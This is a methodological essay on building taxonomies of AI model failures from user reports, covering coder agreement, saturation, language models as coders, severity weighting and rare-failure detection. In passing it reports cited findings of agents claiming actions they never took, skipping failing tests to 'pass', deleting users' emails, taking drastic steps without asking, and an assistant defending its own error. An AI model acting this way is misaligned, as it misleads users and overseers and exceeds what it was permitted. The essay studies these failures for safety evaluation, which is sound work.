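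Two coders then work through the remaining reports independently. They calculate their agreement before discussing any differences, because discussion will bring it close to 100 per cent however good or bad the definitions are. They can settle most disputes by discussion and give the rest to a third person, but they should keep both original codes. Butterfield and colleagues let the participant decide, which is sensible when the coders disagree about what the participant meant, but a participant can't decide whether a borderline case fits a definition.

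If the definitions change, the coders need to recode all earlier reports. Setting some reports aside at the start also helps. Butterfield and colleagues hold back the last 10 per cent of interviews until the categories seem complete, then check whether the incidents from those interviews fit.

Coders need two extra categories for reports that don't fit the taxonomy. One, "too vague to classify", is for reports like "It hallucinated. Completely useless." The other, "clear but new", is for reports that describe an event well but match no definition. Researchers looking for unfamiliar failures should read the "clear but new" reports first. If coders must always choose the nearest existing category, they will file reports that could have extended the taxonomy under familiar failures.

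### The record on reliability

Later writers defending the technique most often cite Andersson and Nilsson (1964), who collected about 1,800 incidents on the work of store managers in a Swedish grocery company. When they had classified two-thirds of the incidents, 95 per cent of the subcategories had appeared. According to Woolsey, different interviewers and collection methods had only a slight effect on the number and structure of the incidents, and other ways of studying the job added no new information.

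Guides to the method usually cite Ronan and Latham (1974) alongside that study. Some later researchers also adopted an agreement index from their paper.

These results come from researchers who set out to test the technique, and ordinary practice is less careful. In *The Critical Incident Technique in Service Research*, Gremler (2004) reviewed 141 studies of services such as hotels, banks and airlines, and examined in detail the 115 that sorted incidents into categories. The average study had 443 incidents and two or three coders.

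| What the 115 studies reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure of agreement between coders | 71 | 62% |
| No measure of agreement | 44 | 38% |
| That the coders worked independently | 51 | 44% |
| Detailed definitions of the categories | 12 | 10% |
| A separate set of incidents to develop or check the categories | 16 | 14% |
| How consistently one coder repeated their own decisions | 5 | 4% |

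In the 45 studies that gave a simple percentage, coders agreed on 85 per cent of decisions on average. Gremler took the lowest figure from each study, so this average may understate their agreement. But he also suspects that some of the 44 studies that gave no figure omitted it because it was too low to convince a reviewer. Two studies used Ronan and Latham's index and averaged 0.88.

No fixed standard exists for an acceptable figure. Service researchers informally use 80 per cent. Butterfield and colleagues give the same figure as Andersson and Nilsson's guideline, but Woolsey reports that guideline as 75 to 85 per cent for categories and 60 to 70 per cent for subcategories. The lower range for subcategories is realistic because finer distinctions are harder to apply.

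High agreement doesn't show that the categories are complete. One group of service researchers analysed 700 customers' accounts and found three kinds of employee behaviour that pleased or annoyed people. When they later asked employees for incidents, they found a fourth kind that the customers hadn't mentioned, which was how staff deal with problem customers. This weakens Andersson and Nilsson's finding that other methods add nothing, at least where different people see different sides of an event. A taxonomy of assistant failures built only from users' reports may similarly lack categories that an engineer or a person affected by the output would have supplied.

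Butterfield and colleagues use nine credibility checks to make the sorting more trustworthy. The right-hand column is an extrapolation to assistants.

| Check | In counselling studies | For reports about assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Tape every interview | Save the transcript when the report arrives |
| Interview fidelity | An expert listens to every third or fourth interview for leading questions | An expert reads a sample of the follow-up questions |
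| Independent extraction | A second person picks out the incidents in a quarter of the interviews | The same, but coders keep disputed incidents for review |
| Exhaustiveness | Log the new categories from each interview | Log the new categories from each batch |
| Participation rate | Require incidents from at least 25% of participants for each category | Set no minimum for serious failures |
| Independent placement | A second person sorts a quarter of the incidents, with a target of 80% agreement | Two people sort everything and publish the agreement for each category |
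| Participant check | Participants review their incidents and categories | Users confirm a short summary of what happened |
| Expert opinion | Two or more experts say whether the categories are useful, surprising or incomplete | Engineers and specialists in subjects such as medicine or law do this |
| Theoretical agreement | State the study's assumptions and compare the categories with published research | Compare the categories with other failure taxonomies |

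Most of the checks transfer well, but the participation rule would be harmful. In a panel of 500 users, a category would need reports from 125 people. Reports of an assistant sending a private letter to a whole building would almost certainly fall short of that number, and the researchers would merge them into a broader category. The rule makes sense for finding what usually helps workers cope with change, but not for finding rare failures.

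Butterfield and colleagues drop a reported incident if two people can't agree that it counts as one. This has a similar drawback, because people are more likely to disagree about unfamiliar failures than familiar ones.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Two coders who assigned categories at random would still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It is the agreement above chance, divided by the largest possible agreement above chance:

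κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table gives two invented cases in which two coders decide whether each of 100 reports belongs in a category.

| | Common category: false claim of finished work | Rare, serious category: exposure of private information |
|---|---|---|
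| Both say yes | 20 | 1 |
| Only the first coder says yes | 8 | 2 |
| Only the second coder says yes | 7 | 1 |
| Both say no | 65 | 96 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 97% |
| Chance agreement | 60.1% | 95.1% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.39 |

In the common category, the first coder says yes to 28 reports and the second to 27. If they chose at random at those rates, both would say yes to 0.28 × 0.27, or 7.6 per cent of reports, and both would say no to 0.72 × 0.73, or 52.6 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore about 60.1 per cent. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), which is about 0.62.

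For the rare category, both coders say no to nearly every report, so they would agree on about 95 per cent of reports by chance, and their actual agreement of 97 per cent is barely better. Of the four reports that at least one coder put in the category, they agreed on only one.

The low kappa is unstable because it depends on so few reports. If the coders had agreed on one more of the disputed reports, kappa would be 0.66. If they had disagreed about the one they shared, it would be slightly below zero, although they would still agree on 96 per cent of reports. To judge a rare category, researchers need to collect more examples for the test or read every disputed report. Reading four reports takes little time, so either coder's "yes" should be enough to send a possible serious failure for review.

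The same correction applies to Gremler's average of 85 per cent agreement. With five categories of equal size, coders would agree by chance 20 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.81. If one category held 70 per cent of the incidents and the other four shared the rest equally, the kappa would be 0.69. Only two of the 115 service studies reported kappa, and their average was 0.745. A study of assistants should therefore publish the kappa for each category alongside the counts.

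### When new reports stop adding categories

Researchers usually stop collecting at saturation, the point at which new reports no longer produce new categories. Flanagan's rule, as Woolsey describes it, was to keep a running count and stop when 100 more incidents added only two or three new behaviours. Flanagan expected this to take between 100 and 4,000 incidents, depending on the complexity of the activity. Woolsey planned 80 interviews about friendship and stopped after 70. Butterfield and colleagues reached saturation much sooner. Their fourth and fifth interviews added 19 new categories, and the next 15 interviews added none.

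The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next report will belong to a new category. That chance is roughly the number of categories with exactly one report divided by the total number of reports. If 12 categories have appeared exactly once in 200 reports, the chance is 12 / 200, or 6 per cent.

This works because the next report is in much the same position as a report picked at random from the 200 and treated as if it had just arrived. The picked report would have needed a new category only if it were the sole report in its category, which is true of 12 of the 200.

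The estimate depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide the failures. In the student trial of ChatGPT described earlier, two of the six failure types appeared only once among 45 failures, so the estimate is about 4 per cent. In Yan's collection of 30 coding-agent episodes, at least 18 of the 24 fault families must have had only one episode, so the estimate is at least 60 per cent. This figure is only a rough guide, because Yan read the bug reports in order of apparent relevance, not at random. But it is consistent with the three reading batches, which added four, four and five new families. Yan stopped because one person could not read more, and says the categories had not reached saturation.

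Broad categories can make a taxonomy appear saturated. If it already has a "false statement" category, the first report of an assistant giving a dangerous dose for a child adds no new category. A team could reach saturation quickly and still miss a new kind of serious failure in its own files. Coders can reduce this risk by flagging any report with a new cause or harm, even if it fits an existing category.

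Even with fine categories, saturation is weak evidence that no rare failures are missing. If one report in 2,000 describes an assistant exposing private information, there is a 90 per cent chance that a sample of 200 contains no such report. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't solve this, because it gives the combined chance of all the missing categories without showing how many there are or how bad they might be. A 6 per cent chance that the next report belongs to a new category could mean sixty different failures, each appearing in one report in a thousand.

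Moreover, both methods predict only future reports, so they can't account for failures that users never notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate examples of failures, and the users tended to rate the more severe kinds as harder to notice. These ratings were opinions about written scenarios, but they suggest that serious categories may be among the last to appear in reports.

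Common failures can be missing too. At the start of that survey, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure, and their answers covered just 14 of the 23 categories the researchers had found on Reddit. The participants then read short scenarios, and each category was familiar to at least one of them. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Some may have said yes just because the scenario sounded plausible. Even so, a useful test of a taxonomy that seems complete is to show users examples from other taxonomies and ask whether anything similar has happened to them.

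### Language models as coders

Language models can process far more reports than people can, and researchers now use them both to find categories and to sort reports into those categories. The best evidence on reports about AI comes from Mittal and colleagues, who used models for both tasks.

One researcher read Reddit posts until they had found 15 describing a failure in each of eight communities, and the team built a first set of categories by hand from these 120 posts. They then gave the definitions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and asked it to look for failures that fitted none of them in samples of 1, 5 and 10 per cent of all the posts. A researcher reviewed every suggestion. This added six categories, bringing the total to 23, and the team stopped when a round produced no new ones.

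Six extra categories are a substantial gain. The model made it practical to read large samples, the largest of which contained 16,350 posts. People might have found the same categories if they had read that many, so the gain doesn't show that the model was better than the researchers at identifying categories.

To test GPT-5.1 as a coder, two researchers classified 95 posts without seeing its answers. The average kappa between them was 0.71. They then settled their differences, and the kappa between the model's labels and their agreed codes was 0.76. Averaged across the categories, the model's precision was 0.95 (95 per cent of the labels it assigned were correct) and its recall was 0.66 (it assigned 66 per cent of the labels it should have).

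Missing a third of the reports matters little for a common failure, but if only one report describes a serious failure, the model may miss that failure entirely. The researchers chose a strict confidence threshold to avoid false alarms. A looser threshold is better for serious categories, because a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm.

The true recall may be lower than 0.66. The model had already detected a failure in 70 of the 95 test posts, and only the other 25 came from a random sample. The model found failures in fewer than 3 per cent of all posts, so 25 random posts would contain about one. The test could therefore hardly measure how many failures the model had missed completely. The test set also included at least five examples of each category, which makes sense for testing the definitions but makes rare categories more common than in practice.

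Other evidence on model coders is encouraging but less direct. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classified failures in the records of AI agents working together. Human experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.88 after several rounds of revising the definitions, and a model agreed with the experts at 0.77. Those coders read complete logs, whereas coders of user reports have to guess more because the reports leave out more.

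Newer models are not always better at this task. Mittal and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, which did worse than GPT-5.1 on the same posts. Researchers who switch models partway through a study should therefore repeat the comparison with human coders. Agreement between two models is not a substitute, because both may make the same mistakes.

It is riskier to let a model create the categories first. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) did this with the 100 conversations that had the lowest satisfaction scores in a test of customer-service chatbots. GPT-5 gave up to two reasons for each low score and grouped the reasons, and a PhD student then checked and refined the groups. The result was four categories:

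- The chatbot failed to grasp key information or what the user wanted (44 per cent).
- It stuck to its planned questions and neglected the user's own (25 per cent).
- It repeated questions that the user had refused to answer (17 per cent).
- It failed to steer the conversation towards its questions (14 per cent).

These groups are plausible, and the work must have been quick. But someone who starts from a finished set of groups will probably correct the details and keep the scheme. The four shares also add up to 100 per cent, so none is set aside for unclassified reports.

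In a study of serious failures, it makes sense for people to build the first categories without a model's suggestions. A model can then read all the reports, propose more categories and code each report. People should read every report that the model marks as possibly serious, along with a random sample of much more than 25 reports that it marks as harmless.

The assistant that failed should not be the one to explain the failure. Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, describes Claude saving files in the wrong project folder. When Beyer pointed this out, Claude argued coherently that the folder was the right one, and Beyer would have believed it if not for already knowing the correct folder. This is one user's anecdote, but a coder who asks an assistant about its own failure could easily get the same kind of answer and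 would be less likely to notice that it was wrong.

### Categories from earlier studies of assistants

Researchers can build on several studies that have already sorted users' complaints about assistants. The categories differ mainly because the studies used different frames.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Consumer Needs*, analysed interviews and 5,894 consumer reviews of voice assistants. To help companies win back dissatisfied customers, they sorted failures by the need the assistant had not met. The assistant might misunderstand a request in a complicated situation, fail to adapt to the individual, or offer too little value. The last category includes both useless features and intrusions on privacy, which a company planning an apology might treat alike but an engineer or a regulator would not.

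*Feedback by Design* (2026) interviewed users of conversational agents such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor. It describes three broad types of breakdown: the agent loses the context, produces unreliable content, or complies too much or too little. One participant complained that ChatGPT "just tells me what I want to hear". Several inexperienced users did not know they could give feedback, so failures that mainly affect beginners may be scarce in any collection that relies on feedback buttons.

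Beyer's taxonomy is the most detailed account by a single user. It lists 22 patterns from more than 660 hours of legal research with Claude and assigns each a cause, such as training or model architecture. Its best argument is that "hallucination" covers at least six different failures. These include inventing a fact to fill a gap, presenting a partial analysis as complete, and confirming an answer when asked to check it. A user would need to respond differently to each. The taxonomy also has a category for errors that fit nowhere else.

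The causes are less convincing, because a user can't observe whether an error came from the training data or the architecture. Beyer wrote the taxonomy with Claude, and no independent coder has tested it. An independent coder would probably have noticed that the list of 22 omits a pattern the paper highlights, in which the assistant defends a mistake after the fact.

Mittal and colleagues offer the best starting point for assistants that take actions. They sort failures by how the agent departed from what the user expected, and their 23 categories fall into seven groups:

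| Group | Categories | Share of 6,623 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 3 | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence | 4 | 26.8% | It ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | It reports actions it never took |
| Limits of autonomy | 6 | 15.7% | It takes a drastic step without asking |
| Social norms | 4 | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should |
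| Exposure of information | 1 | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names to a stranger |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1 | 1.9% | It skips failing tests in order to "pass" them |

These are shares of Reddit posts, mostly from communities interested in coding or running models at home, so they don't measure how often assistants fail. The taxonomy excludes mere lack of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. The tenant's wrong notice period would have no obvious category unless the coder treated it as a false citation or unjustified confidence.

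The caterer's report shows how poorly these schemes translate into one another. It exactly matches Mittal and colleagues' category of execution misrepresentation. In *Feedback by Design*, the nearest category is unreliable content, which would also cover an invented reference. In Beyer's list, a coder could defend at least three choices: an incomplete result presented as complete, an omission in a complex task, or a mismatch between words and actions. Under Li and colleagues' scheme, the coder would have to decide which of the caterer's needs the assistant had failed to meet. Researchers who want to combine collections will therefore have to recode the original accounts, which they can do only if the earlier studies kept them.

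## Weighting failures by severity and frequency

A taxonomy lists the kinds of failure, but a developer also has to decide which to fix first. In an invented example, a developer receives 137 reports in a month. In 120 of them, the assistant ignored a formatting request and the user lost a minute or two. In 15, it falsely claimed to have finished a job, as with the caterer's emails, and the user lost money. In two, it gave a parent adult dosing instructions for a small child's medicine, but somebody noticed in time. Ranking by number of reports would put the formatting failures first and the dosing errors last.

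### What a count of reports mixes together

A raw count of reported failures depends on how readily people report them, how much they use the system and how often it causes harm per use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separated these factors for conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that chatbots encouraged the thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But conversations on the subject grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60 to 33 per cent. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve, so someone relying on that count alone would have inferred a sixfold increase in harm.

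The estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which Mengesha and colleagues also applied to other chatbots. When they allowed for rough margins of error, their model gave only a 58.6 per cent probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

Counts can also include the same event many times. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected posts on X that showed AI systems apparently deceiving their users or acting against the users' wishes. The 895 credible posts described 698 incidents, and 112 of the posts were about a single agent that had deleted someone's emails. The study's software for removing duplicates also wrongly merged six separate cases of Claude deleting data into one. The developer in the example should therefore check that the two dose reports come from two families.

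To correct for unreported failures, the developer divides each count by the reporting fraction for that kind of failure:

estimated failures = reports / reporting fraction

Suppose that an audit of random conversations, like the recall test described earlier, gives these fractions:

| Kind of failure | Reports | Reporting fraction | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (ignored formatting) | 120 | 2% | 6,000 |
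| Costly (false claim of finished work) | 15 | 10% | 150 |
| Life-threatening (adult dose for a child) | 2 | 40% | 5 |

The correction widens the gap in frequency between minor and life-threatening failures. There were 60 reports of minor failures for each report of a life-threatening one, but the estimated ratio of actual failures is 1,200 to 1. The gap widens whenever people report serious failures more readily, so a better estimate of frequency makes it more important to account for severity. The correction also can't recover a kind of failure that nobody reported, because dividing zero reports by any reporting rate gives zero.

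### What makes a failure severe

Most severity scales for AI incidents rate consequences. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and distinguishes ten types of harm, such as physical harm, property damage and financial loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes a similar scale, whose top level covers more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The other four levels have to cover everything from a lost minute to a national disaster, so the scale is too coarse for sorting users' reports. A developer needs a scale with examples from ordinary use, such as an hour of wasted work, a lost month's rent or a night in hospital.

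Rating each type of harm separately can hide severe cases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of escalation criteria to ten incidents. Two of these, psychological harm from chatbot conversations and a wave of non-consensual deepfakes, reached level 3 in several categories but never level 4, although regulators had treated them as severe. The scale's descriptions didn't fit distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, and the scale had no rule for combining several level 3 ratings. Raters of user reports should therefore also give an overall rating.

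Reversibility needs its own field. Gomez and colleagues ask whether anyone can contain the damage, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and restore the social situation. The caterer could have sent the four missing emails in a minute, but that might not have brought back a customer who had gone elsewhere.

Severity also depends on who is hurt. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores the severity of a possible harm separately from the likelihood that a particular user will suffer it, each from 1 to 7. Advice to take on a large debt gets the highest likelihood score if the user has no income. The victim may not be a user. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 public incidents involving children, including one in Almendralejo, Spain, where students used an application to make fake nude images of female classmates who had never used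 it.

Finally, raters should score the potential harm that the form records. The two wrong doses harmed nobody, so a scale of actual harm would rank them below the caterer's lost orders. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the plan for a British hospital study, adapted a standard index of medication errors so that raters judge how likely an error would have been to harm the patient if nobody had intercepted it. Gomez and colleagues found that an exposed database on a platform for AI agents caused harm of level 2 to 3 but could have caused harm of level 4 or 5.

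Potential harm is harder to judge, because people can imagine a fatal outcome for almost any failure. Jiao and colleagues had two coders flag cases with a plausible worst-case risk, and the coders agreed moderately (kappa = 0.58).

Confidence that the event happened should be recorded in its own field. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave each post a single score from 0 to 9 for both the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour. Of their 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which could mean partial evidence, a minor incident or doubts about credibility. A developer would need to respond differently to each of these.

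### Who should rate it

The form asks users for facts and leaves severity ratings to analysts, because users can't always judge severity. The students in Castillo and Hartson's film experiment mostly agreed with the experimenters, but those students could see what had gone wrong. Advice is harder to judge. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated how confident they felt about chatbots' advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those that experts considered flawed.

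Experts also disagree when they rate harm. For the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the same ten incident reports for ten types of harm. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily, was only 0.31. Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but agreement is also low in medicine, where raters have had longer to practise. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* found a kappa of 0.21 among Korean nurses who rated harm to patients.

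Raters seem to agree more on how to rank harms than on exact scores. In *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated prompts about disability for harm. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4 and they agreed moderately on severity, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Each rater also gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability, which is a reason to include people from affected groups among the raters.

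*Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients* offers a good procedure for rating potential harm. Three senior specialists from other hospitals independently rated each error as if it had reached the patient. They didn't know what had happened to the child, so the outcome couldn't influence them. The researchers used the rating that at least two specialists gave. If all three ratings differed, they left the error out of the main analysis and discussed it individually. For assistant failures with three different ratings, it would be safer to use the highest until someone has investigated.

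Language models can help with the large number of minor reports. In the MIT pilot, several models agreed with the reviewers' final ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, although the reviewers' own agreement was low. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o with clinicians on 1,350 pairs of ratings. In 61 pairs (4.5 per cent), the clinician rated the potential for harm as high and the model did not. The 1,350 pairs include harmless cases, so the model must have missed more than 4.5 per cent of the dangerous ones.

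### Multiplying scores

Failure mode and effects analysis, a method widely used in the aerospace and car industries, combines severity and frequency in a single score. A team maps a process, lists the ways it could fail and rates each one, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

The developer might use a simpler version, scoring formatting failures 1, false claims 3 and wrong doses 5 for severity, then multiplying each score by the number of reports. Formatting then gets 120 points, false claims 45 and wrong doses 10.

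The result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 are ordinal, so they rank failures by severity but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Scores of 1, 10 and 1,000 keep the three kinds in the same order of severity, but the totals become 120, 150 and 2,000, which reverses the ranking by total.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) sets out further objections from the engineer John Bowles. The 1,000 possible combinations of three ratings produce only 120 different products, so very different risks can share a number. A small disagreement about a rating can also change some products much more than others. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, probability and detection give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product and only 24 to the second.

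Shebl and colleagues also compared the predictions of two hospital teams with 22 reported incidents involving two antibiotics. The teams had predicted the kind of failure in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample is small and incomplete, but it shows that experts can overlook a recurring failure.

A team can still use the method, without multiplying the ratings, to list failures that nobody has reported. The method also makes the team consider how hard each failure is to detect, which matters for assistants because their users miss so many.

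### Expected harm

A better calculation weights each type of failure by how bad it is compared with the others. For example, a developer might consider a costly failure as bad as 50 minor ones, and a life-threatening failure as bad as 10,000 minor ones. The expected harm from each type is its weight multiplied by the estimated number of failures of that type.

| Kind of failure | Ordinal score × reports | Harm weight × estimated failures |
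|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 × 120 = 120 | 1 × 6,000 = 6,000 |
| Costly | 3 × 15 = 45 | 50 × 150 = 7,500 |
| Life-threatening | 5 × 2 = 10 | 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 |

The weights reverse the order. If the developer applied them to the raw reports, the totals would be 120, 750 and 20,000, making the wrong doses 167 times as harmful as the formatting failures. Correcting for unreported failures reduces that ratio to about eight, so without the correction the developer would rank the failures correctly but greatly exaggerate the difference.

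Widely spaced weights have a precedent in AI risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines six levels of harm with upper limits spaced increasingly far apart. Before rounding, the second limit is 34 times the first, and the sixth is 233 times the fifth.

The figure of 50,000 is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from two reports. If reports arrive independently, their number varies by chance from month to month around an expected count. Two reports are compatible with an expected count anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2. At the lower end, two or more reports would arrive in only 2.5 per cent of months. At the upper end, two or fewer would arrive in 2.5 per cent of months. This range is the 95 per cent interval. Dividing by the reporting fraction and multiplying by the weight gives the range of expected harm:

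| Kind of failure | Expected reports, 95% interval | Estimated failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 99–143 | 5,000–7,200 | 5,000–7,200 |
| Costly | 8.4–24.7 | 84–247 | 4,200–12,400 |
| Life-threatening | 0.24–7.2 | 0.6–18 | 6,000–180,000 |

The wrong doses could therefore account for anywhere from about the same amount of harm as the formatting failures to 25 times as much. One more report of a wrong dose next month would change the central estimate a lot, while one more formatting complaint would barely change it.

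Even these ranges are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the reporting fractions were known. In the hypothetical recall test, the interval for serious failures ran from 23 to 88 per cent. If users reported 20 per cent of the wrong doses rather than 40 per cent, the central estimate would double to 100,000.

An expected harm calculation makes its assumptions visible, so a critic can change them. But it needs two sets of numbers the developer may not have. Without an audit to estimate the reporting fractions, the calculation is mostly guesswork.

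### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid the arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid of frequency against severity in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Talbot (2018), a practitioner, defends matrices, arguing that they keep a workshop on track, focus decision-makers on the highest priorities and present complicated information simply. These advantages matter to a team that has an hour to sort thirty kinds of failure.

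However, Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that they can give identical ratings to very different risks and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. The developer's example shows both problems in a typical matrix:

| Failures per month | Weight under 10 | Weight 10–1,000 | Weight over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | Medium | High | High |
| 10–1,000 | Low | Medium | High |
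| Under 10 | Low | Low | Medium |

The matrix rates all three kinds of failure "medium", although the expected harm from the wrong doses is about eight times that from formatting. If a fourth kind had 20 failures a month and a weight of 1,500, its expected harm would be 30,000. That is less than the 50,000 for the wrong doses, but the matrix would rate it "high".

Cox found matrices least reliable when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe risks tend to be rare, where they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Failures of AI assistants probably follow this pattern, since a product that often endangered lives would not stay on sale. More careful design helps a little. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's rules for colouring the cells, including that a green cell should never touch a red one. The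 matrix above follows that rule and still fails, so matrices are better for presenting estimates than for making them.

### When one report is enough

Somebody should look into the wrong doses today, and the developer can see this without a formula. Medicine has rules for such cases. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy and Procedures*, which applies to American health care organisations, calls for an immediate investigation when a safety event causes a patient's death, severe harm or permanent harm. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* page describes a list of inherently serious medical conditions that medicines often cause. Regulators give reports of these conditions special attention, regardless of the statistics.

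A rule for assistants should also cover potential harm, because both children in the example escaped unhurt. Gomez and colleagues include three triggers that don't require confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control over a system. For consumer assistants, the list might also include dangerous medical doses, encouragement of suicide, and irreversible actions taken without permission.

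The main advantage of this rule is that it needs neither a reporting fraction nor a harm weight. Two reports are weak evidence of how often a failure happens, but one good transcript can prove that it is possible, and the developer can then try to reproduce it.

Still, having a list doesn't guarantee a quick response. In a comparison of 4,520 drug-safety signals, the median time from first report to warning was about ten years for conditions on the European list, the same as for other signals. When the supporting reports were well documented, the median was about two years. Better documentation may not have caused the difference, but the finding suggests that a developer should ask for missing details as soon as a severe report arrives.

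Some reports will be false alarms, such as jokes, misunderstandings or faked screenshots, but a quick check of the transcript should remove many of them. Ongoing harms are harder to handle. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because a rule that reacts to every such case would raise alarms constantly, they suggest reacting instead to abnormal changes in the rate or severity, as banks do with fraud losses.

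The rule also gives no guidance on the other 135 reports. Fifteen people lost money, and none of their cases would trigger an investigation on its own. A useful remedy from Gomez and colleagues is to group incidents with the same cause and assess their combined harm.

### Whose weights?

The strongest objection to expected harm is that nobody can measure how many badly formatted answers are as bad as one overdose. The weight of 10,000 is a value judgement, and the developer, who pays for the repairs, has a financial interest in which weight is chosen.

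*AI Harmonics* (2025) uses only the order of severity, to try to avoid such judgements. It measures how far each category of harm is concentrated among the more severely affected groups. This is a reasonable way to describe a collection of incidents, but order alone can't settle the developer's choice. The formatting failures are more frequent and the wrong doses are worse, so any ranking of the two implies some judgement about how many formatting failures are as bad as one wrong dose. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 imply that five formatting failures are as bad as one life-threatening dose, which is also a value judgement, and one that few people would defend if they saw it written down.

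The better response is to publish severity and frequency separately, with the report counts, reporting fractions and intervals, so that readers can apply their own weights. The developer can then test whether the ranking survives other reasonable choices:

| Weights (minor, costly, life-threatening) | Expected harm | Ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 50, 10,000 | 6,000; 7,500; 50,000 | Life-threatening, costly, minor |
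| 1, 200, 100,000 | 6,000; 30,000; 500,000 | Life-threatening, costly, minor |
| 1, 20, 10,000 | 6,000; 3,000; 50,000 | Life-threatening, minor, costly |
| 1, 50, 1,000 | 6,000; 7,500; 5,000 | Costly, minor, life-threatening |

With the central estimates and a weight of 50 for costly failures, wrong doses rank first if their weight is above 1,500. Most people would probably accept a weight that high, although some might argue for a lower one because pharmacists and parents catch most such errors. At the bottom of the interval, 0.6 failures a month, the weight would have to exceed 12,500. The developer should therefore look for more cases while the investigation continues.

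The order of the other two is much less certain. False claims of finished work rank above formatting failures only if one false claim is at least 40 times as bad as one formatting failure, and reasonable people could disagree about that. The developer could ask the 15 people what they lost, or start with the repair that takes less work.

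## How many reports it takes to detect a rare failure

The developer could investigate the wrong doses because two parents had reported them. A rare failure enters the taxonomy only if somebody reports it, and a short formula gives the probability of at least one report.

### The chance of at least one report

Let p be the share of conversations in which the failure occurs, r the reporting fraction and N the number of conversations. Any one conversation leads to a report with probability pr, and to no report with probability 1 − pr. If conversations are independent, the chance that all N pass without a report is (1 − pr) multiplied by itself N times. So:

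chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − pr)^N

Suppose an assistant exposes private information in one conversation in 100,000. One team runs a benchmark of 5,000 ordinary prompts, with scoring that catches every failure, so r is 100 per cent. Another recruits a panel of 10,000 users who each have 20 conversations a week for four weeks.

| Method | Conversations | Expected failures | Reporting fraction | Chance of at least one report |
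|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 5,000 | 0.05 | 100% | 5% |
| Panel | 800,000 | 8 | 5% | 33% |
| Panel | 800,000 | 8 | 50% | 98% |

The panel will encounter the failure about eight times, while it will probably never appear in the benchmark. But if users report only 5 per cent of these failures, the panel will more likely than not report none of the eight. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one report, N has to be about 3/(pr). That is 600,000 conversations if users report half of these failures and 6 million if they report 5 per cent. The same panel would need 30 weeks to reach 6 million.

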